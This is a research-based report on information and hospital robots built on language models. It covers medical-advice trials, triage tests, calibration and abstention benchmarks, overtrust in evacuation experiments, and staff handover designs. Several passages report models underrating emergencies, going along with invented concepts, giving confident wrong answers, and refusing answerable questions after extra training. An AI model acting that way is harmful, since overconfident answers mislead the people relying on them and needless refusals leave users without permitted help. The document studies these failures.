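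Some hospital robots cannot alert staff. The bedside robot in *Effect of a communication robot in the prevention of postoperative delirium* could chat about the time and the weather, but it could not alert the nurses, even if a patient told it about an emergency.

### What people take away from a model's advice

Language models do very well in medical examinations. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether ordinary people make better medical decisions with a model's help. *Nature Medicine* published the study online on 9 February 2026, but the participants talked to the models between August and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which are all now well behind the best models.

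The 1,298 participants were adults in the United Kingdom. Each received one or two of ten written scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had drawn up the lists of relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the models or to a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

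Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models did much better when given the same scenarios directly.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
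|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only 69 per cent of conversations with participants. Participants included a relevant condition in their final answer in about a third of cases, so the larger drop came after the model had already mentioned one.

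The first loss is mainly due to missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's opening message described only part of the problem. Seven of those 16 participants added symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Doctors ask questions because people without medical training can't be expected to know which details matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

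The second loss has more to do with how the models presented their advice. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of these were correct. Participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones, as 38.7 per cent of the conditions in their final answers were correct. Some judged the advice by how it was delivered, including one who noted that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A robot with a friendly face and a steady voice could easily make this tendency worse.

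The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Poor communication was only part of the problem. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right action only 56.3 per cent of the time on average, so a patient who understood and followed the advice would still often have done the wrong thing. For a hospital robot, recommending the right action matters more than naming the condition, because the patient mainly needs to know whether to wait, book an appointment or go to the emergency department.

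The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a scenario. Someone who is really ill can feel where it hurts and answer a follow-up question that no scenario covers, but may be too frightened or confused to answer well. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

In some scenarios in the study, models scored above 80 per cent on related examination questions while their users scored below 20 per cent. When a language model played the patient in place of the human participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time. Suppliers may offer examination scores or simulated conversations as proof of safety, but neither shows how a robot performs with real patients.

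### Newer models

More recent models would probably do better on the same scenarios, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models will lead to better results for users. No comparable trial seems to have been done yet with members of the public using the models of late 2026. Published trials can also be hard to match to a product. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), only half of the 58 randomised trials that named a family of models gave enough detail to identify the version.

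The best-known test of a newer system is Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues' *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to answer questions from the public. The researchers tested it without patients, using 60 cases they wrote themselves. Three doctors agreed on how urgent each case was, and the researchers presented every case in 16 variations, which gave 960 replies.

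The service rated 52 per cent of the emergencies as less urgent than the doctors did. It advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, for example, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it also overestimated the urgency of 65 per cent of the non-urgent cases. A robot that made the same errors would send nurses many patients with minor complaints and tell some of the sickest patients to wait.

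In many of the missed emergencies, the model had detected the danger. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a release from the researchers' institution, describes an asthma case in which the model's explanation mentioned early signs of respiratory failure but it still advised waiting. The service's suicide alerts were also unreliable, appearing more consistently in lower-risk cases than when someone described a specific plan for self-harm.

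Friends and relatives also affected the advice. In borderline cases, the odds of a different recommendation were 11.7 times higher when the message included a friend or family member playing down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The size of the effect is uncertain (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6), but the situation is common in hospitals. For example, a woman may bring her confused father to the robot and say that he is just tired, and the software should still treat his confusion as a warning sign.

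Some of these failures may come from the test itself. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared the strict test format with messages written as patients write them. Across 17 scenarios, five leading models scored 6.4 percentage points higher with the natural messages. On the asthma case, three models were right 0 to 24 per cent of the time when they had to choose from fixed options, and every time when they could answer freely. The researchers also tested six leading models on the 60 original cases in four formats, but they caution that changing the format can affect the scoring as well as the advice.

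The 52 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a robot would miss an emergency. The model in a robot can usually answer freely, which should reduce missed emergencies, but it also receives short, spoken and partly misheard questions, which neither test included.

### The osteoarthritis robot in Enschede

Researchers at the University of Twente worked with Medisch Spectrum Twente, a hospital in the Dutch city of Enschede, on a robot with a narrower scope. It answered questions only about osteoarthritis, a disease in which joint cartilage wears away. They chose osteoarthritis because it is common and long-lasting, and patients need frequent guidance (Van 't Klooster, Capasso and colleagues, 2026, *A GPT-reinforced social robot for patient communication*).

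The robot was a Furhat, a head and neck with an animated face projected onto the inside of a translucent mask. Microsoft's cloud service turned the patient's speech into text, which the software sent to an OpenAI model. The model looked for an answer in websites that the hospital's rheumatology department had approved, and Amazon's speech service read the reply aloud. The robot also copied the patient's facial expressions, including fear and anger. The researchers meant this to make the conversation more personal, though patients who are afraid may not want the robot to mirror their fear.

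In the first test, 20 people aged 20 to 55 had a simulated conversation in a laboratory about taking medicines. They liked the robot's novelty but found it slow. For the second test, at the hospital, the team switched from GPT-3.5 to the faster GPT-4o and had the robot say "I will think about it" while it waited for the model's reply. There, 21 osteoarthritis patients aged 43 to 77 and seven health professionals spoke with it, following a list of topics that the rheumatologists had helped write.

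Afterwards, patients rated the experience an average of 2.13 on a scale from −3 to +3, and professionals rated it 1.89. In interviews, most people said the information was accurate and relevant. One patient suggested that the robot should do more to check whether people had understood, and two professionals noted that it sometimes put four or five pieces of advice into one sentence.

All these results concern how people felt about the robot. The rheumatology department had approved the questions and answers beforehand, which is a useful safeguard, but Van 't Klooster and colleagues do not report how many of the robot's spoken replies were medically correct, and they did not test what patients had learned. The study had no control group, so it is unclear whether a leaflet or a tablet would have done as well.

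The professionals know the subject, so their opinion that the replies were accurate carries some weight, and much more than that of the patients, who were asking about things they didn't know. In the University of Twente's *Social robot with AI shows promise for patient and clinician acceptance* (2026), the lead researcher warns against reading the results as evidence of better care.

### What approved sources prevent

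Restricting a robot to approved sources keeps out advertising, forum posts and quack remedies, and makes invented treatments less likely. When a reply is wrong, staff can compare it with the source passage and correct whichever contains the error. The restriction also gives doctors a say in what the robot tells their patients, and Van 't Klooster and colleagues found that this made the hospital's staff more willing to accept the robot.

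If the restriction is only an instruction to the model, the model may still invent details, as happened in the tests on Schiphol's flight data. It is safer for ordinary code to check that the search has found a suitable passage, just as it can check for an empty gate field.

An accurate passage can still be wrong for the person asking. Osteoarthritis leaflets often mention anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which help many people but can be dangerous for someone with heart failure or kidney disease. Cardiovascular disease was common among the patients at MST. If one of them asks what to take for a sore knee, a robot without access to the patient's record could cause harm by accurately quoting an approved page.

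The way software stores documents can cause the same problem. Retrieval systems usually cut long texts into short pieces and search those. The American Diabetes Association's main table of diagnostic thresholds has a heading that limits it to people who aren't pregnant. If the software separates the rows from the heading, a search for "blood sugar diagnosis" may return the thresholds alone. The robot could then tell a pregnant woman whose blood sugar is 180 mg/dL an hour into her glucose test that diabetes starts at 200 mg/dL, although her result is high enough for a diagnosis of gestational diabetes. An engineer can prevent this by storing the heading with every piece and labelling each piece with the patients it applies to.

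Warnings can also disappear when the model shortens a text. A leaflet may spend one paragraph on exercises for a painful knee and end with a warning to see a doctor immediately if the joint is hot and swollen and the patient has a fever, because this may be an infection. A model asked for a brief spoken answer may keep the exercises and drop the warning. The professionals complained about too much advice in one sentence, so longer replies aren't the solution. It is safer to store the warning as fixed text that the software always adds, and to keep the rest short.

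The hardest failure to prevent is reassurance that delays care. Most people who ask about a headache have nothing serious, so approved pages rightly say that most headaches pass. But someone with a bleed in the brain might be reassured by that and go home. Adding more approved pages about headaches won't solve this, because the robot has to recognise that this person's case is different. It needs to ask whether the pain came on suddenly and, if it did, send the person to the emergency department.

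### The case for answering

Despite these risks, a robot that refuses every health question also fails patients, some of whom have no one else to ask. The nurse at the desk may have thirty people waiting, the patient may have been too embarrassed to ask what a doctor's word meant, or nobody on duty may speak the patient's language. A robot can explain "hernia" as many times as the patient needs. Constant referrals can also annoy people, and one family carer complained about them in *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot*, a study at a geriatric hospital in Paris.

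There is some evidence that people learn from such conversations. In *Robot-enhanced diabetes care for middle-aged and older adults living with diabetes*, 30 people with diabetes talked to a prototype robot intended for community pharmacies, and their knowledge of the disease improved. The study was small, and knowing more about diabetes does not guarantee that people will make the right decision when they are unwell. Still, robots can help most, and with the least risk, by providing general education.

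Patients who can't ask a hospital's robot rarely get a doctor's full attention instead. They can use a phone to ask a system that the hospital has never checked. According to Mount Sinai, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, only about 43 per cent of all the participants' choices of action were correct, and the control group, which had no model, did no better than the rest. The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health don't recommend that people give up such tools, but they advise anyone with worsening or worrying symptoms to seek care directly.

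A hospital robot also has an advantage over a chatbot used at home, because there are nurses in the building. If a chatbot can't tell whether a headache at midnight is serious, it must either send the person to the emergency department or tell them to wait until morning. A robot in an outpatient hall can call a nurse to look at the patient within a few minutes. It can therefore call for help on much weaker signs of a serious problem, as long as the hospital has enough nurses to respond.

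## When the robot should hold back, and how people react to its mistakes

A hospital robot should call a nurse even on weak signs of an emergency, because missing a real one may be fatal, while a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. With ordinary questions, the robot can answer, ask the visitor a clarifying question first, or hand the question over to a person. The best choice also depends on the likely consequences of each option.

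### Answering or handing over

Let p be the chance that the robot's answer is right, L the cost of a wrong answer and H the cost of a handover. A right answer costs nothing, so answering costs (1 − p)L on average. It is the better choice when this is less than H:

(1 − p)L < H, or p > 1 − H/L

Minutes lost are a convenient unit for comparing wrong answers with handovers. Suppose wrong directions to the toilets delay a visitor by two minutes and a handover takes five. The threshold is 1 − 5/2, which is below zero, so the robot should always answer, because even a bad guess wastes less time than waiting for a member of staff.

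Suppose a wrong answer about a departure gate makes a traveller miss her flight and wait 300 minutes for the next one. The threshold is now 1 − 5/300, or 98.3 per cent. Even an answer with a 97 per cent chance of being right would delay her by nine minutes on average, compared with five for a handover.

Under Chow's rule, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives it, a program should decline to answer if the probability that its best option is correct is no more than 1 minus the penalty for declining. The penalty for a wrong answer is set at 1.

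The threshold depends heavily on how much time a wrong answer wastes and how long the wait for staff is. If a wrong gate led to a missed flight only one time in ten, and otherwise to a ten-minute walk, L would average 39 minutes and the threshold would fall to 87 per cent. The software can use the departure time to distinguish a traveller with two hours to spare from one with ten minutes. If the wait for staff is 20 minutes and a wrong answer still wastes 300 minutes, the robot should answer only when its confidence is above 93.3 per cent.

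Staff also make mistakes, which the simple rule ignores. If a member of staff is right with probability q, the expected loss from a handover is H + (1 − q)L, and the threshold becomes q − H/L. This makes a big difference for gates. In the earlier illustration, a flight's gate changes at a rate of 0.1 an hour, the robot's data is five minutes old and the walk takes 25 minutes. Even if the robot hears the question perfectly, its answer has only a 95.1 per cent chance of still being right when the traveller arrives. Under the simple rule, the robot would send every such question to the desk. But a clerk with live data can't foresee a gate change either, and would be right 95.9 per cent of the time. The threshold is therefore about 94 per cent, so the robot should answer.

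Minutes are not a useful measure of the harm from a missed heart attack. Any reasonable value of L puts the threshold so close to 100 per cent that nobody could estimate p precisely enough to apply it. For chest pain, a fixed rule of always calling a nurse is safer than a calculation.

### Asking a question first

Asking the visitor a short question can be better than either alternative. In the table, the question is assumed to take 15 seconds and to raise the chance of a right answer from 95 to 99 per cent.

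| What the robot does | Average loss, toilets | Average loss, departure gate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 0.1 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Asks one question, then answers | 0.27 minutes | 3.25 minutes |
| Hands over | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

For the gate, asking first is clearly best. For the toilets, the question takes longer than the mistakes it prevents.

Language models can't be relied on to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on pictures paired with instructions for a robot and measured how often they held back instead of going ahead. The models held back in 41.3 per cent of cases when the instruction referred to something missing from the scene, but in only 2.6 per cent when it could refer to more than one thing. More reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models hold back less often. These were physical tasks, but a request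 about "the Denver flight" can be just as ambiguous. Ordinary code can count the matching flights and have the robot ask for the departure time whenever there is more than one.

### When confidence does not match accuracy

Chow's rule is optimal only if the program knows the exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. The robot's software has only an estimate of p, its confidence. Suppose it reports 99 per cent confidence on gate questions but gets only 90 per cent right. Under the rule, the robot answers, because the expected loss is three minutes and a handover would delay each traveller by five. But ten out of 100 travellers miss their flights, and the average loss is actually 30 minutes.

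A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Good calibration is necessary for the rule but not sufficient. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. A robot that is right 99 per cent of the time and always reports 99 per cent would answer every gate question, including the one in a hundred it gets wrong.

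The software also needs discrimination, which means being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) measured this on much harder material in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry and then attempt 87 of them. The estimates scored 0.714 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one conjecture that the model settled and one that it didn't, it had rated the first more promising about 71 per cent of the time.

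### How well language models signal uncertainty

Part of the problem comes from how developers test models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when uncertain scores higher than one that doesn't answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

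One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At the gate threshold of 98.3 per cent, the deduction would be 59 points. This matches the time at stake at the airport, where a right answer saves five minutes compared with a handover and a wrong one loses 295 minutes, or 59 times as much.

Language models that state how likely they are to be right tend to overestimate it, especially on hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, which reported 88 per cent confidence on average and were right 79 per cent of the time. One task was to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. When the guess had to fall within a year, the models reported 34.2 per cent confidence, but the true probability was 9.6 per cent. On easy questions,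 they often reported too little confidence. Models that reason before answering did much better on the age task than those that reply directly. All 11 models are now at least a generation old.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later tested 15 models, some of them newer, using the Brier score. This averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. An answer given with 90 per cent confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among the four options and always stating 25 per cent confidence.

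The worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model. Larger models beat smaller ones in every family, and GPT-5 did worse at its lowest reasoning setting. This is a problem for information robots because visitors won't wait long for a reply, and some robots, like the one in Nuremberg, run shrunken models on the device. A deployer that reads about the calibration of a supplier's best model should check which model the robot uses.

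Letting a model decline to answer is simpler than asking it for a number, but the results vary widely between models. *FinCutBench* (2026) includes 1,800 multiple-choice finance questions about January to September 2026, with "I don't know" as an option. GPT-6 Astra chose that option 96.4 per cent of the time and got 98.4 per cent of its remaining answers right. That accuracy would just meet the threshold for the gate, but a robot this cautious would send nearly everyone to the desk. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 87.4 per cent of the time and got only 75.6 per cent of the rest right.

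On science questions, the same GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer only 0.2 per cent of the time. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models, including Sol, and found rates from zero to 63 per cent. The researchers then replaced the correct option with a wrong one, which should have made every model decline far more often. The rates rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and for six of the eight models the rise could have been chance. How often a model declines therefore seems to depend more on its general caution and on the test than on whether a right answer is available.

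Retrieval doesn't remove the trade-off between declining unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests models on retrieved text, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 87.7 per cent of the questions it should have declined and attempted 78.7 per cent of those it could have answered. A robot with these rates would send about a fifth of its answerable questions to staff and still attempt one in eight of the unanswerable ones. Extra training in when to decline made models refuse more of both answerable and unanswerable questions. One model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 57.9 to 24.5 per cent, and it was no more accurate than before on the questions it still attempted.

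The wording of the question also matters. In *PhantomBench* (2026), six fairly small open models went along with invented concepts 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what the concepts meant, but 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether they existed. A visitor who has misread a letter may ask the way to a clinic that doesn't exist, so the software should look for the clinic in the hospital's directory before it asks the model for a description.

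A model's internal activity may be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports well-calibrated signals of accuracy in that activity, almost unrelated to the stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal reduced the calibration error. A supplier could try this with an open model, but a deployer that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to its internals.

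For now, a robot's estimate of p should come mainly from outside the language model. The software can check whether the flight number matched exactly one record, how old that record is and whether the gate exists, and combine this with the robot's measured accuracy on that type of question. Low stated confidence from the model is still a good reason for the robot to ask or hand over, but the robot should not answer just because the model states high confidence. The software also has to act on the estimate. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that even a well-calibrated model will make avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it does.

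### Why the listener is a weak check

If the software doesn't catch a wrong answer, only the visitor can. She asked for the gate because she didn't know it, so "B15" sounds as plausible to her as "B18". Speech also leaves no record, so if she later passes a departure board, she has to compare it with her memory of the answer. If she ends up at the wrong gate, she can't tell whether the robot gave the wrong gate or she misremembered it.

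People who aren't sure of the way usually hesitate, slow down or say "I think", and the person asking relies less on their directions, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *TrustNavGPT*. A robot's speech program normally reads a guess as smoothly as a gate number from a live feed. Confident delivery influenced some participants in the medical study by Bean and colleagues, even though they were only reading text on a screen.

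### The 2016 evacuation experiment

People may keep following a robot even after they have seen it fail. The best-known evidence is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a study of 42 volunteers, mostly college students, who weren't told what it was about. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016).

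While the volunteer was in the room with the door shut, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot stood in the smoke, lit up in red, and pointed to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had come in through.

In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers also ran smaller tests of other failures. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but people still followed it when the alarm went off. In another, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people in that test didn't take the safe way out, and some headed for the dark room even though furniture blocked it.

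These results are striking, but the groups were small. Only 13 people in the main experiment saw the robot guide badly. Even if one in five such people would refuse to follow it, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all 13 would follow. The volunteers also knew they were in a study, and may have assumed that the university wouldn't lead them into danger. Robinette and colleagues suspect that the volunteers, under time pressure, came to see the robot as an authority figure.

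A larger experiment produced nearly the same result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm on unsuspecting participants and had a robot offer to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The different versions of the experiment involved 112 people in total, and 95.28 per cent followed the robot.

Simulations on a computer screen produced very different results. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) put people recruited online in a virtual office with a fire alarm and 30 seconds to get out. If the robot had earlier taken a direct route to the meeting room, 71 per cent of people followed it, compared with only 24 per cent if it had taken a detour.

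Whether people follow a robot also depends on what others around them do. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports a virtual experiment in which 75 per cent of participants followed a robot that led them to an exit. This fell to 60 per cent if the robot had made a mistake earlier, to 45 per cent if a crowd ran the other way, and to less than 12 per cent if both happened. When the robots stayed in place and pointed, no more than 27 per cent followed their directions, even without a mistake or a crowd.

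*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger explains the difference, perhaps because frightened people are glad to let someone else take responsibility. An information desk is usually closer to the calm simulations, which suggests that people there would stop trusting a robot after seeing it fail. But they have to notice the failure. A detour is obvious, whereas a traveller who is given the wrong gate number has no reason to doubt the robot until she reaches the gate.

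### Whether a body raises trust

The greater trust in physical robots than in robots on a screen in these experiments could come from the robot's physical presence or from the danger, because the physical experiments also had real smoke or a real alarm. Wagner describes a more direct comparison of virtual, filmed and physically present robots, which found little difference in how well people understood the robot's directions. It did not measure whether people believed them.

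*Overtrusting robots* argues that people trust a humanlike robot differently from a robot arm in a car factory. The argument is plausible but doesn't show how large the effect is. An airport could measure it by giving the same answers, including a few harmless planted errors, in the same voice through a robot and a touch-screen kiosk, and counting how many people act on the errors. Until someone does this, a deployer has no good reason to assume that Boston Logan's Amelia, a figure on a screen, needs fewer safeguards than San José's robot, José.

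### Apologies, explanations and corrections

After a mistake, a robot can apologise, promise to do better, explain what happened or correct the error. The timing of the message seems to matter as much as its content. In the virtual office, an apology or a promise straight after the detour made no significant difference to how many people followed the robot later. When the robot gave the same kinds of message during the emergency, as people were deciding whether to follow it, about the same proportion followed it as followed a robot that had made no mistake. The effect of timing is clearer for promises, because the early and late apologies didn't differ significantly. Robinette and colleagues left out the 29 per cent of participants who couldn't say afterwards what the robot had told them, so the messages would probably work less well on people in general.

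One of the messages that worked was "This exit is closer." The exit was about as far away as the other one, and participants didn't check. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, likewise found that explanations made people in a simulated emergency more likely to follow a robot when the crowd was going a different way. This should worry deployers, because an apology or an explanation can restore people's trust without making the next answer more accurate.

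In *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021) studied a failure much closer to those of an information robot. They showed 326 people a video in which a guide robot takes a visitor to the wrong floor because it gets out of the lift when someone else does. Depending on the version, the robot apologised, explained how it could tell it was on the wrong floor, did both, or did neither.

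| What the robot said | Liking (1 to 5) | Perceived capability (1 to 5) | Intention to use it (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, compared with none | 3.67 against 3.38 | 3.56 against 3.81 | 4.57 against 4.24 |
| Explanation, compared with none | No significant difference | 3.78 against 3.60 | No significant difference |

An apology made viewers like the robot more but think it less capable. These effects were small, though, and the mistake hadn't delayed the viewers themselves. In every version the robot then took the visitor to the right room, so the study doesn't show how much a correction helps. For a traveller about to walk to the wrong gate, the correction matters more than anything else the robot says about its mistake. "I said B15, but the gate is B18" tells her where to go, whether or not the robot also apologises. The robot has to say this while she can still hear it, so its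 software should keep checking the record until she leaves.

For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. It made 43 errors in front of customers, such as dropping a capsule or brewing without one, and people visibly reacted to all but one. They smiled at 60 per cent of the errors and physically helped the robot with 44 per cent. Some people lost patience when it made several errors in one visit. In 13 visits of this kind, people walked off or turned to something else in six and complained or mocked the robot in seven, but they also helped it in nine.

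A robot would have difficulty using such reactions to detect its mistakes, because people smiled just as often when nothing had gone wrong and took almost 19 seconds on average to react to an error. By then, many visitors to an information desk would have left. Reactions might reveal that a robot has misheard a question or fallen silent, but they would not reveal a believable wrong answer, such as the wrong gate, because the traveller would leave without noticing the error.

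### Warnings that the robot may be wrong

The cheapest safeguard is a sign or a spoken sentence such as "I can make mistakes." No published trial seems to have counted how many visitors to an information robot check an answer after such a warning. In the 2016 experiment, people still followed the robot after being told it had broken down. This is discouraging, though the test had few participants and they thought the building was on fire. Cameron and colleagues cite earlier work in which advance warnings, or a display of the robot's confidence, helped people understand what a robot could do, but they add that both take time.

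A general warning comes with every answer, so it doesn't tell people which ones to check. If the robot is right 98 per cent of the time, 49 out of 50 people who check will find that the answer was right, and regular visitors will soon stop checking. Whether the warning protects the deployer legally is a separate question.

A warning should work better if it appears only when there is a reason for it. From "This gate has changed twice today, so please check the screen before you board", the traveller learns what might be wrong and what to do about it. A percentage is less useful, because she would have to work out whether "I am 96 per cent sure" is good enough, and the number may be badly calibrated anyway. The software can apply the threshold for her and then answer, ask a question or call someone.

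### Sources, times and printed slips

A robot can give people the source and time of its information so they can check the answer, instead of giving a general warning. For example, "Gate B18, according to the airport's flight list at 13:42" takes a few seconds longer to say than the gate alone. The time is more useful than the source, because a traveller who remembers it at 14:20 can tell that the answer is old.

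Naming a source may also backfire. People in the virtual office accepted "This exit is closer" without checking, and "according to the airport" could reassure travellers in the same way, even if the robot has read the wrong row. A source helps only if people can check it with almost no effort. An airport could place the robot beside a departure board and have it point to the flight's row as it answers. The traveller would then read the gate herself and easily notice a mismatch.

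Unlike a spoken answer, a printed slip gives the visitor a record. It can show the question as the robot understood it, the answer, the source and the time, and a traveller can show it to an employee instead of explaining everything again. But a slip can't be updated. If it lists gate B18 and the flight moves, the slip still looks official, and the traveller may trust it more than a new announcement they only half hear. Slips therefore suit directions and opening hours better than gates. A slip for a gate should at least print the time in large type, next to a reminder to check the board.

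In a hospital, a printed slip lets staff check the robot's answer, which they can do better than the patient. If a patient asks about his blood sugar and the slip shows both his question and the robot's reply, the nurse or doctor who sees him next can spot a misheard number or a missing warning in a few seconds. This works only if he goes on to see a nurse or doctor, so the slip should say where to take it, and the robot should never print a reassuring reply for someone with signs of an emergency.

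## Handing a question over to staff

Suppose an outpatient asks a robot when his heart scan is, and the software finds no appointment under his card. In a handover, the nurse sees his question and the result of the failed search on her screen before she speaks to him. A guide robot in Shenzhen instead gave a stock reply in such cases, which sent patients to the nursing staff to start again.

| | Telling the visitor to find someone | Handover |
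|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The robot has no answer | The robot has no answer, the visitor asks for a person, or the software detects a problem |
| Who receives the question | Anyone the visitor can find | A person or team on duty |
| What goes with it | Whatever the visitor remembers to say | The question, the robot's reply, the records it used and its location |
| How long it takes | Nobody knows | The software measures the wait and tells the visitor |
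| Who confirms the answer | Nobody | The visitor or the person who took the question |

The right recipient depends on the question. Any clerk can give directions, but only someone with access to the records can look for a missing appointment, and questions about symptoms should go to a nurse. The software therefore needs the duty roster as well as a list of departments. If the first person doesn't accept a request within, say, 30 seconds, it should go to the next person on the roster.

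The message to staff should include the visitor's own words and the robot's interpretation of them. If the robot mishears "B15" as "B50" and passes on only "directions to B50", the clerk will repeat the mistake. The message should also include anything the robot has already told the visitor, so the clerk can correct any errors and doesn't get blamed for them. It should leave out personal details that the clerk doesn't need.

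Staff may accept a request without answering it. To check, the robot can ask "Did you get what you needed?" with two buttons on its screen, or the clerk can close the request after speaking to the visitor. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, nurses read patients' conversations with a language model afterwards and filled in gaps. That works for patients whom the nurses will see again, but a traveller will probably have left the terminal by then.

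### The robot at a Japanese train station

Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues ran an early and unusually detailed test of a robot that calls for help, over six days at a terminal station in Japan. They first reported it in 2008 and published the full account, *Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station*, in 2011. Their robot, Robovie, was 120 centimetres tall, with two arms and a wheeled base. It waited near the stairs from the platform and could direct people to 38 places.

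Much of the equipment was installed in the building rather than on the robot. Pressure sensors covered 4 by 8 metres of floor and located people to within about 21 centimetres on average, so the robot could approach them and point in the right direction. The robot spoke louder when a sound meter measured noise above 70 decibels. A human operator could follow a conversation through six ceiling cameras and the robot's microphone. The speech recogniser could recognise only about 100 words.

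The operator did not follow conversations until the software asked for help, which it did after any of these events:

- a motor overload, or continuous contact with a touch sensor for more than five seconds
- a phrase such as "That isn't what I asked"
- no audible answer after the robot had offered directions twice
- more than ten actions in a row without giving directions
- three or more offers of directions in a row

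The operator's screen then turned red. The operator listened to the visitor and chose the robot's next action from a list, such as directions to the bus stop. When the visitor left, the software took over again. Operators needed little more than two hours of training, because they mostly replaced the speech recogniser and left the gestures and movement to the software.

The researchers alternated between periods with and without an operator on call. The robot gave correct directions to 29.9 per cent of 77 visitors without an operator and 68.1 per cent of 91 visitors with one. The researchers counted a visitor as a success if the robot gave at least one correct set of directions, even if it failed on other requests. Many people were only testing the robot, for example by asking the way to a vending machine they could see a few metres away.

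Most of the remaining failures were visitors who left before the operator took over, so the wait limited the benefit of having an operator. Some visitors also complained about slow replies. Shiomi and colleagues suggest that the robot fill the pause with a word such as "etto", the Japanese equivalent of "well". An information robot could help more by telling the visitor that it is calling a member of staff and how long this usually takes.

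The visitors didn't know about the operator. Shiomi and colleagues considered this acceptable for directions but wrote that visitors must know if a service uses personal information. A patient may tell a machine things he would not want a stranger in another city to hear.

### The situations that the software missed

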